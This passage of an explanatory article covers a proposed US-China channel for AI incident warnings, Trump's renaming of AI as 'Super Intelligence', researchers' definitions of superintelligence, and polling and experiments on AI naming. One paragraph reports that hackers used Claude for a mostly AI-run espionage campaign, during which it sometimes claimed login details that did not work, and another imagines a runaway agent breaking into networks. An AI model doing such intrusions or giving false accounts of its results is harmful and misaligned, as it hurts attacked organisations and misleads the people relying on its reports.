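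A government could use older arrangements as models for the details. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. They later set up centres in Washington and Moscow that exchange notices around the clock. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the same centres for urgent messages about cyber incidents.

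| Question | Agreed by both governments | Proposed by American officials | How older nuclear arrangements work |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a message? | An AI or SI incident, with no definition | A threat to national security | A list of specific events |
| Who sends and receives it? | The two governments, with no office named | Unclear | Permanent centres with staff on duty |
| What do they share? | No details | Notice of risks | Short notices in a standard format |
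| What happens next? | No details | Protocols for specific emergencies | Follow-up messages or talks between officials |

For an AI incident, the process would probably start with a company, because developers and cloud providers can often see what their systems are doing when governments can't. If a company in California found that one of its AI agents, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, was breaking into networks in several countries, the company would first have to tell the US government. Officials would then decide whether the incident was serious enough to report to China. If so, the office in charge would send a message.

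A useful first message could be short. It would give the time, the networks affected, whether anyone had ordered the attack, and what the Americans were doing to stop it. A duty officer in Beijing would confirm receipt, have the message translated and pass it to people who could protect Chinese networks. The two sides would keep exchanging updates until the agent had stopped. The United States would not have to share the model or explain how it detected the problem.

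Speed matters most when officials are deciding whether to send anything. The warning may arrive too late if they wait until they understand the incident, but the other side may stop paying attention if they report every fault. Experts from both countries have discussed a possible way to set the threshold. At an unofficial meeting in Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 participants used specific scenarios to work on sorting AI risks into tiers. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says they also compared what each side means by "loss of control". A government channel could use such tiers, for example by requiring a message only for the most serious ones, but neither government has announced that it will.

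Even a well-designed channel works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two militaries had been connected by a telephone link for 15 years.

### Whether the two names matter

The AI used in one recent attack was dangerous but far from a "super intelligence". In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed what CSIS describes as the first documented cyber-espionage campaign carried out largely by AI. Hackers affiliated with China had used the company's model, Claude, against 30 organisations and broken into several of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but also reported that it sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work.

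Both the Chinese and American wordings cover this attack, most of which an AI agent carried out. The Chinese term, "AI incidents", applies to AI of any ability. The American term, "SI incidents", also covers a system this limited, because the naming order gives SI the broad legal definition of AI.

The word "incident" is a bigger problem, because espionage is deliberate and governments don't normally notify each other of their own spying. Trump said after the Beijing summit that Xi had brought up American cyberattacks on China, and added, "what they do, we do too". If the United States had reported the 2025 campaign through the channel, it would in effect have been accusing China, which would probably have rejected the accusation. The United States might still have been able to complain privately through the channel, but this would not have given either side a new reason to cooperate.

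The runaway agent from California is a better case for the channel because both governments would want it stopped, and the United States would want China to know that it had not ordered an attack. But an American officer following the naming order would write "SI incident", and a translator in Beijing might write *chaoji zhineng*, which is also the usual Chinese term for superintelligence. The duty officer there could think that the Americans had lost control of a machine far more intelligent than people, rather than an ordinary AI agent.

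Officials could prevent this misunderstanding with one sentence in the channel's rules saying that SI and *rengong zhineng* mean the same thing there. A standard form for describing the system and what it was doing would also help. With either solution, each country could keep using its own term.

The rules would need to be reviewed if Congress narrowed the definition of Super Intelligence to the most capable systems. The California agent might then still count as AI in Beijing but no longer count as SI in Washington, and China could expect a warning about it that American officials no longer thought they had promised. A joint rule based on harms, such as attacks on hospitals or power grids, would avoid this problem because it would not depend on how intelligent the system was.

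### How much the agreement is worth

Unnamed analysts cited in The News International thought that the AI dialogue might be the summit's most consequential result and would matter more in the long term than the extension of the tariff truce. Their argument is reasonable because the truce extension lasts only until 10 January, while a working channel could help in a crisis years from now. In May, Brookings had similarly called the agreement to hold talks a significant and neglected outcome.

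The opposite assessment is based on what the governments left out. They set no limits on AI systems, didn't promise to report incidents and announced no way to check what the other side was doing. The administration has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan, so it evidently doesn't see the dialogue as a step toward wider rules. The Geneva talks had the same subject and similar ambitions, and they ended with the administration that started them, so this dialogue may not last either.

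The summit's other results were modest, so the agreement could be the most important one without mattering much. Its value depends mostly on the channel, since governments can talk about risks for years without changing anything. Even a rarely used channel could be useful if officials on both sides trusted it and knew what to send. By mid-November the two governments had published no rules for it, and the American official most involved in the talks still described it as something he hoped to build.

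## What researchers mean by superintelligence

Computer scientists complained about the word "artificial" decades before Trump did. John McCarthy chose "artificial intelligence" in 1955, when he and three colleagues proposed the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. He had recently worked with the mathematician Claude Shannon on a volume of papers called *Automata Studies*, and was disappointed that few contributors wrote about intelligence. He wanted a name that stated the goal openly. He later said that he also wanted to avoid "cybernetics", the existing name for the study of control in machines and animals, so that he wouldn't have to argue with its founder, Norbert Wiener.

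Some people who came to Dartmouth disliked his choice. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had written a program that proved theorems in logic, kept calling their work "complex information processing" for years. Arthur Samuel, whose program learned to play draughts, thought that "artificial" suggested something phony, according to Pamela McCorduck's history *Machines Who Think* (1979). Trump makes almost the same complaint, that the word sounds fake. Researchers in Britain often preferred "machine intelligence". In 1985 the philosopher John Haugeland discussed "synthetic intelligence", comparing it to a synthetic diamond, which is a real diamond that someone made.

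Unlike "super", none of these names implies that machines are superior to people. Trump seems to have chosen "super" while looking for a grander adjective. In July 2025 he said of AI that "it's not artificial, it's genius", according to Hendrix's *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (2026). His first poll on the name, on 19 September 2026, offered "superior", "extreme" and "supreme", according to Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026). "Super" was not among the choices, so he probably didn't intend the clash with the researchers' term.

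David Litt, a former speechwriter for President Barack Obama, has the opposite complaint about the old name. In *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters* (2026), he argues that the way people talk about AI already puts "far too much emphasis on intelligence, and far too little on artifice".

### From "ultraintelligent" machines to superintelligence

The idea of a machine more intelligent than any person is nearly as old as AI research. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design a better machine than any person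 could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

The process could start with a machine that falls far short of Good's definition. A machine that was better than people only at designing machines might be enough, even if it were very bad at law or poetry. Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement, and some politicians who want to prevent superintelligence are trying to stop self-improvement first.

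The philosopher Nick Bostrom was using the modern word by 1998, when he published *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998). In a piece for the website Edge, he described a general intelligence that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". The definition that most people now quote, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds" people's mental abilities in "virtually all domains of interest". That wording allows for a few exceptions, but it excludes a machine that beats people at only a limited set of tasks, as *Hyper Intelligence*, an overview from the engineers' association IEEE, explains. A chess program, for example, is not a superintelligence.

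"Greatly exceeds" is harder to pin down. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, an entry on a website for AI safety researchers, offers a scale for a single field:

- A subhuman system does worse than most people.
- A par-human system does about as well as most people.
- A weakly superhuman system beats most people all the time and everyone most of the time.
- A strongly superhuman system beats everyone by a significant margin.
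- An optimal system plays or works as well as anything possibly could.

On this account, a superintelligence is either strongly superhuman or optimal in each cognitive field. Without "optimal", no machine could qualify, because a careful child can always draw at noughts and crosses and no machine can do better than draw against such a player.

A machine can also outperform people without having better ideas. Bostrom's book distinguishes thinking better from thinking faster and from combining many minds. In the Edge piece, he noted that an artificial neuron can run a million times faster than a biological one, and that each new copy of a program starts with everything its predecessors learned. A company running thousands of fast copies of a merely competent AI programmer could outdo any human programmer.

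### What companies and lawmakers mean by it

AI companies have described superintelligence in different ways. In 2023 OpenAI used the word for future systems dramatically more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. That year, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of AI ability whose highest level, artificial superintelligence, is a system that outperforms every human across a wide range of non-physical tasks. In 2024 Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote of "powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. In 2025 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone, which describes a product more than a level of ability. Giella still found several definitions among developers in December 2026, though most refer to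 something hypothetical that exceeds human abilities.

Campaigners and lawmakers need a definition of superintelligence because some of them want to ban it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, called for a prohibition in its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which describes systems that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A Senate bill from the same year set a lower threshold. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises the bill's definition as a system that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition in most domains, and potentially modify itself to escape human control.

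Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September 2026, almost three weeks before Trump chose the word. The announcement was *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, includes in its definition any system that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. It also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

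| Definition | How broad the ability must be | How it must compare with people |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | All intellectual activities | Far surpasses the cleverest person |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly exceeds |
| Yudkowsky, 2016 | All cognitive domains | Beats everyone by a significant margin, or is optimal |
| Google DeepMind researchers, 2023 | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Beats everyone |
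| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significantly outperforms everyone |
| Legisletter on S. 2938, 2025 | Most domains | Matches or exceeds |
| Sanders and Casar, 2026 | A broad range of domains or tasks | Matches or exceeds |
| Trump's naming order, 2026 | No minimum | No comparison |

Every definition except the one in Trump's order compares the machine with people and requires some breadth, but the thresholds differ widely. A system that did the work of a competent lawyer, doctor, translator and programmer, but never outperformed the best people in those fields, would count as artificial superintelligence under Sanders and Casar's definition but not under Bostrom's or Good's.

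### The Chinese term

Chinese writers used *chaoji zhineng* for the researchers' idea long before 2026. The translation of Bostrom's book came out under that title in 2015. Usage varied, though. In a September 2025 speech, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, used *chaoji rengong zhineng*, literally "super artificial intelligence", for a future system that improves itself and surpasses people in every area. His term includes *rengong*, Chinese for "artificial", the word Trump wants to remove.

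Outside technical writing, the phrase has a looser meaning. *Zhineng* is also the "smart" in the Chinese word for smartphone, so *chaoji zhineng* can sound like "super-smart" in an advertisement. But someone who reads about AI policy would probably think of Bostrom's idea first.

This means Xi may have misunderstood Trump. If the interpreter said *chaoji zhineng*, Xi may have thought Trump was talking about a future kind of machine rather than renaming the present kind. He could then have responded warmly to the subject without realising that Trump was asking him to change a name. This is a guess, because nobody has published the interpreter's words. It would fit Trump's report that Xi "seemed to like" the term, but politeness would explain that equally well.

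### What a ban on "super intelligence" would cover

Critics object mainly that one term now covers both ordinary software and a machine that many people want banned. Tech Times UK raised the problem the day after Trump's UN speech. The Statement on Superintelligence is a good test of how serious the problem is, because it is short and well known. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates and calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The number of signatories has since passed 71,000.

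The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably. If "superintelligence" had the government's definition of AI, they would be asking to prohibit the development of any machine-based system that, given objectives set by people, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing a real or virtual environment.

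A weather service could not build a new forecasting model that learns from past storms. A hospital could not train software to flag tumours on scans, and a bank could not improve the program that spots stolen cards. The word-counting spam filter could perhaps stay in use, because the Statement concerns development. But a filter that learns from each day's junk mail reports is always under development, so its owner might have to stop it from learning.

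The conditions for lifting the ban would also stop making sense if a single category covered both spam filters and machines that outperform all humans. Experts already agree that spam filters are safe and controllable, and the public plainly wants them, but experts don't agree about machines that outperform all humans. Spam filters would stay banned until there was a consensus about the most dangerous machines in the category.

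Replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence" also makes the Statement contradict itself. Its introduction welcomes "innovative AI tools" that may bring health and prosperity, and contrasts them with superintelligence. A federal employee who followed the naming order when summarising the Statement would have to write that the signatories welcome Super Intelligence tools and want to prohibit superintelligence.

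Nobody is likely to read the Statement so literally, and a law can include its own definition of superintelligence. If Congress passed the Sanders-Casar bill, courts would apply the bill's definition, even if Trump's agencies called a spam filter "super intelligence". The definition matters because violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, and the sponsors want companies to face a "corporate death penalty".

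The bill would ban superintelligence and any system with a "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that the bill lists six such traits and that having any one of them is enough for a system to be banned. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The bill's sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current systems.

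That conclusion seems right, based on the wording Reason quotes. But the criticism is weaker than it looks, because Sanders and Casar also want to pause advanced AI development and may intend the bill to cover today's best models. Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, a term the current bill uses once and doesn't define.

*Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports a December speech in which Sanders distinguished the pause from the ban. An official who summarised the speech using "SI" for both technologies would obscure that distinction.

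### Replies to the objection

Spelling and context distinguish the two meanings in careful documents, but the press has already mixed up the spellings. Newsweek spelled the government's label as one word, while the Associated Press spelled the researchers' idea as two. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Sanders asking whether people really want "a super intelligence" that could act independently of human control. Defenders of the name can answer that many English words have two meanings, and that readers can usually tell from spelling and context which one a writer intends.

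Listeners can't use spelling to tell the two meanings apart. On 13 November, while a fault kept flights grounded across the United States, a reporter asked the secretary of homeland security, Markwayne Mullin, about a possible AI error. Mullin answered, "We call it 'SI' around here", and said that he could not rule anything out. Hendrix thought Mullin almost seemed to be joking. Someone who knew only the technical meaning could have thought Mullin suspected that a superintelligence had grounded the flights.

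As AI systems improve, context also becomes less useful for telling which meaning is intended, because both meanings will more often make sense in the same sentence. Ten years ago, a sentence about software that speeds up AI research or breaks into computers by itself was clearly about the future, but today it could describe a product on sale.

A stronger reply is that "super" is accurate because existing systems already exceed experts in some fields. The premise is true, since chess programs have been strongly superhuman for years and the most capable general models now do advanced work in many subjects. These models are also contributing to AI development, the activity that Good thought decisive. According to Reason, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed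 most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

How much this proves depends on the definition. The best models of 2026 plausibly meet the Sanders-Casar test, which requires only human-level performance across a broad range, without specifying whether the human is average or outstanding. Bostrom's test requires outperforming humans by a large margin in nearly everything, so excelling in some fields is not enough. Meta's Alexandr Wang also places superintelligence in the future. In any case, the reply does not justify calling simpler AI systems, such as spam filters, superintelligent.

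An alarming name could also help by making officials take the risks more seriously. Trump gave this idea a little support on 4 December, when he said that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". But he had said much the same at the UN while rejecting international controls. In the passage of his order that Hendrix quotes, Trump justifies the name by citing the technology's promise and its "limitless opportunities", so officials are learning it as a term of praise.

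Officials also have better reasons for concern than a name, because models that can break into computers or speed up the development of their successors pose the same risks under either term. Someone who hears spam filters called Super Intelligence may also find warnings about superintelligence less believable. In mid-September, Trump's slogan was "whoever wins AI wins." By the time he promoted a new government website, it had become "whoever wins Super Intelligence wins," which suggests that the new term has changed his policy little.

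## What polls and experiments show about the name

Trump's complaint that "artificial" sounds fake implies that the word lowers people's opinion of the technology and that "super" would raise it. Researchers could test both claims, but nobody appears to have published a survey or experiment that tests the name "super intelligence". The nearest evidence comes from experiments with other names for similar technology. Trump's own online polls are much weaker evidence.

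### Trump's online polls

On Saturday 19 September, Trump asked people on Truth Social and X to choose between "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence. The table gives the results that Tech Times UK reports. Its last column combines the two polls, counting every vote equally.

| Option | Truth Social (over 64,000 votes) | X (over 226,000 votes) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior Intelligence | 41% | 41.5% | 41% |
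| Extreme Intelligence | 38% | 27.8% | 30% |
| Supreme Intelligence | 21% | 30.7% | 29% |

"Superior" won on both platforms, though most people voted for something else. The next day Trump removed "supreme" because, he wrote, it was "losing badly to both" other names. That matches the Truth Social figures, but on X "supreme" finished ahead of "extreme". El Universal's *Trump mantiene encuesta sobre cambio de nombre de "inteligencia artificial"* (2026) reported the run-off between the two remaining names that Sunday, and "superior" again led on both platforms.

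None of these polls let people vote to keep "artificial intelligence", and neither did the later poll that the naming order cites, in which "super" beat "superior". Someone who was happy with the old name could only pick a replacement or not vote. So the polls show which new name some voters preferred, but not whether they wanted a new name.

The voters were also self-selected. Anyone with an account could take part, including people outside the United States, and those who saw the polls were probably more likely than most people to follow Trump. Self-selection can greatly distort a result. In a hypothetical country of a million adults, 300,000 want a new name for AI and 700,000 don't. If 10% of the first group vote in an online poll but only 1% of the second group do, the new name wins by 30,000 votes to 7,000, or 81% of the vote, although only 30% of adults want it.

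More votes would not correct this error, because the result would still be 81% if turnout doubled in both groups. A random sample of just 1,000 adults would usually come within three points of the true 30%.

### Whose numbers were falling

Press coverage connected the new name with AI's growing unpopularity, though Walker gives no polling figures. The White House could have been worried about public opinion of AI or of Trump's handling of it. The two can differ, since someone can like AI and still dislike Trump's policy, or the reverse. YouGov asked about Trump's handling of AI in *Do you approve or disapprove of the way Donald Trump is handling* (2026), a one-question poll dated 15 September.

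There is better evidence that opinion of AI itself has declined. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March, almost six months before Trump's first naming poll, that Americans used AI more but viewed it less favorably, and that seven in ten expected it to cut jobs. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the day before that naming poll, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances and worried about jobs.

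CNN's chief data analyst, Harry Enten, cited an October survey by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos that put Trump's approval on AI at 30%, according to *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum* (Charles, 2026). That rating is low, but a single survey doesn't show that it fell.

AI's rating rose after the name changed. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, reports a survey conducted on 1–5 October, starting two days after Trump signed the naming order. In that survey, 46% of respondents viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, chance could easily explain a change of up to about four points in either figure, so the six-point drop in unfavourable views is probably real.

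There is little reason to credit the new name for the improvement. Many respondents had probably barely heard of the name by then. Walker notes that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had issued alarming warnings in early September, so that month's figure may also have been unusually bad, and ratings that dip after bad news often recover on their own.

Other October surveys found the public still wary. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% of respondents to an AP-NORC Center poll held that view. In ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, but respondents were evenly divided on whether it was good or bad for them personally. Much of their worry was about things a new name can't change. 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer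 systems, and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs.

A comparison of Google searches is the closest thing to national data on the name itself. Charles reports that Enten found people in all 50 states searched for "artificial intelligence" more often than "super intelligence" over the month to 29 November. Enten concluded that "basically nobody is picking up on this name change". The data suggest that the new name had not replaced the old one in everyday use. But searches don't show whether people approve of a term, and some people who searched for "super intelligence" may have been looking for the researchers' idea.

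Enten also said that Americans dislike Trump's name changes in general, including "super intelligence". The poll figures that Charles quotes are a poor guide to opinion of that name, because they are about adding Trump's name to the Kennedy Center, a performing arts venue in Washington. In that poll, 11% supported the change and 71% opposed it.

### Experiments with other names

An experiment can separate the effect of a name from everything else in the news. Researchers describe the same system to everyone but randomly assign which term each person sees. If the groups answer differently, the term is the likely cause.

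*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) compared ten terms for systems that make or support decisions. In the first study, 397 people, most of them British, each rated one term without being told anything else about the system. The table shows how much of the variation in their answers the choice of term explained, from 0% (the term made no difference) to 100% (the term alone determined every answer).

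| Quality | Variation explained by the term | How "artificial intelligence" compared |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 44% | Less familiar than "computer", more than "robot" |
| Tangibility | 36% | Less tangible than "computer", more than "algorithm" |
| Competence | 18% | More competent than "algorithm" or "machine learning" |
| Controllability | 14% | Less controllable than "computer program" or "robot" |
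| Human-likeness | 14% | More human-like than most of the other terms |
| Complexity | 11% | More complex than "automated system" |

These results count against Trump's claim that the old name makes the technology seem less impressive. People who read "artificial intelligence" thought of something more capable than those who read "algorithm", "automated system" or "machine learning". But none of the ten terms included "intelligence" without "artificial". The word "intelligence" may have impressed people in spite of "artificial", in which case a different adjective could still make the technology seem more impressive.

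The term mattered much less when people were asked about specific tasks. Langer and colleagues also asked whether the system would do worse or better than a human at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness. On a five-point scale, ratings for the other terms differed from those for "artificial intelligence" by at most 0.14 points, and chance could explain all of the differences. Ratings varied by as much as 1.8 points between tasks. The researchers suspect that comparing the system with a human made people think of every term as "not a human".

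Their second study put six of the terms into short stories about a workplace and asked 622 people how fair and trustworthy the system's decisions were. People trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence", and considered the algorithm and the statistical model fairer too. The study found no effect on answers to a longer set of questions about fair procedures. The best term also depended on the job, with "sophisticated statistical model" getting the highest ratings when the system judged an employee's performance and the lowest when it assigned maintenance work.

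In these studies, the name was associated with high expectations of what the machine could do and lower trust in letting it make decisions about people. Trump therefore has a point if he means trust, though not because "artificial" sounds fake. A grander name could widen the gap between expectations and trust.

Two experiments from 2025 tested whether people react to being told that AI produced a text. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt showed a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people a news article about a proposed policy. Those who saw an AI label thought the article less accurate and were less interested in the policy, but they supported it just as much. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* compared messages labelled as written by AI, labelled as written by a human, or not labelled.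 The AI label did not make the messages less persuasive, as measured by people's ratings of a policy from 0 to 100.

Both experiments suggest that the letters "AI" do limited damage. They are only indirect evidence about the name, because the label also indicates who wrote the text. A reader who distrusts machine-written articles might distrust them just as much if they were labeled "SI".

In the most recent experiment, Hou, Hao and colleagues changed the wording of whole articles (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). They gave Americans seven or eight pages about chatbot technology or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Some versions described the technology in human-like or flattering terms. For example, recommendation systems were "smart engines" in one version and "complex sets of algorithms" in its plainer counterpart.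 A separate group read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. After the researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, 815 remained, including 97 in the catastrophic-risk group.

The human-like wording made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing control and AI's overall impact on society, and was inconclusive on the thirteenth. But readers of the articles about catastrophe came away with a worse view of AI's impact on society. The results were about 147,000 times as likely if opinions had changed as if they hadn't. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, makes a change almost certain but doesn't measure how large it was.

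Even these articles did not clearly make readers more afraid of losing control of AI. If several pages of explicit warnings had no clear effect, reading one adjective once probably wouldn't do much. Hou and colleagues point out that small effects could still build up when people encounter the same language repeatedly, and a government spreads a name by repeating it.

### Why "super" could raise admiration and fear together

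Unlike the terms in these experiments, "super intelligence" sounds like something many Americans already fear. Charles reports that in a September poll by CNN and the research firm SSRS, 88% said they were worried about AI becoming smarter than humans. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Enten concluded that the new name could make things worse for Trump.

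His argument is plausible but untested. The people in these surveys were judging a machine that outthinks humans, not a new name for the software on their phones. Some might hear "super" as praise, as in "supermarket", and feel nothing. Others might be both impressed and alarmed. An ordinary favourability question could miss this, because a gain among the impressed would cancel out a loss among the alarmed.

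Names can also affect supporters of different parties differently. At the UN, Trump mocked the change from "global warming" to "climate change". In an experiment on those two names that Jonathan Schuldt and two colleagues published in 2011, 44% of Republicans agreed that "global warming" had been happening, while 60% agreed that "climate change" had. About 87% of Democrats agreed in both cases. The question also described temperatures as "going up" in one version and "changing" in the other, so the name may not explain the whole difference. Still, the 16-point difference among Republicans is large, and an average across all voters would have hidden most of it.

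### An experiment that would settle it

A good test would need at least three names. Participants would all read the same short description of existing systems, such as a chatbot, a tumour-spotting program and a spam filter, but each would see it under only one name: "artificial intelligence", "machine intelligence" or "super intelligence". Comparing the first two names would show whether "artificial" does any harm, and comparing the last two would show what "super" adds. Researchers could not separate these effects by testing only "artificial intelligence" and Trump's "super intelligence".

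The questions would have to measure admiration and fear separately, by asking how capable, real and frightening the technology seems and how easily people could control it. Researchers should also ask whether the government should restrict it and which systems the name covers. Answers to the last question would show how many people think "super intelligence" means a future machine, as experts who object to the term expect.

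Trump's involvement complicates the design because Americans may react to him rather than to the word. Half of each group could therefore read that he chose or rejected the name they were given, while the other half read nothing about him. Many people would still recognise "super intelligence" as his name for AI, so it would help to repeat the experiment in another English-speaking country, where fewer people would have followed the story.

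Researchers need roughly 1,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups when opinion is split about evenly. An experiment testing three names, each with and without Trump, would need six groups, or about 9,600 people. A follow-up after participants had read their assigned name for several weeks would address whether repetition matters, a question Hou and colleagues left open.

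A pollster such as AP-NORC could get a first answer much more cheaply by asking a random half of its next sample whether "artificial intelligence" is developing too fast and the other half whether "super intelligence" is. The results would not separate admiration from fear, but they would be the first real measurement of whether Trump's name for AI helps.
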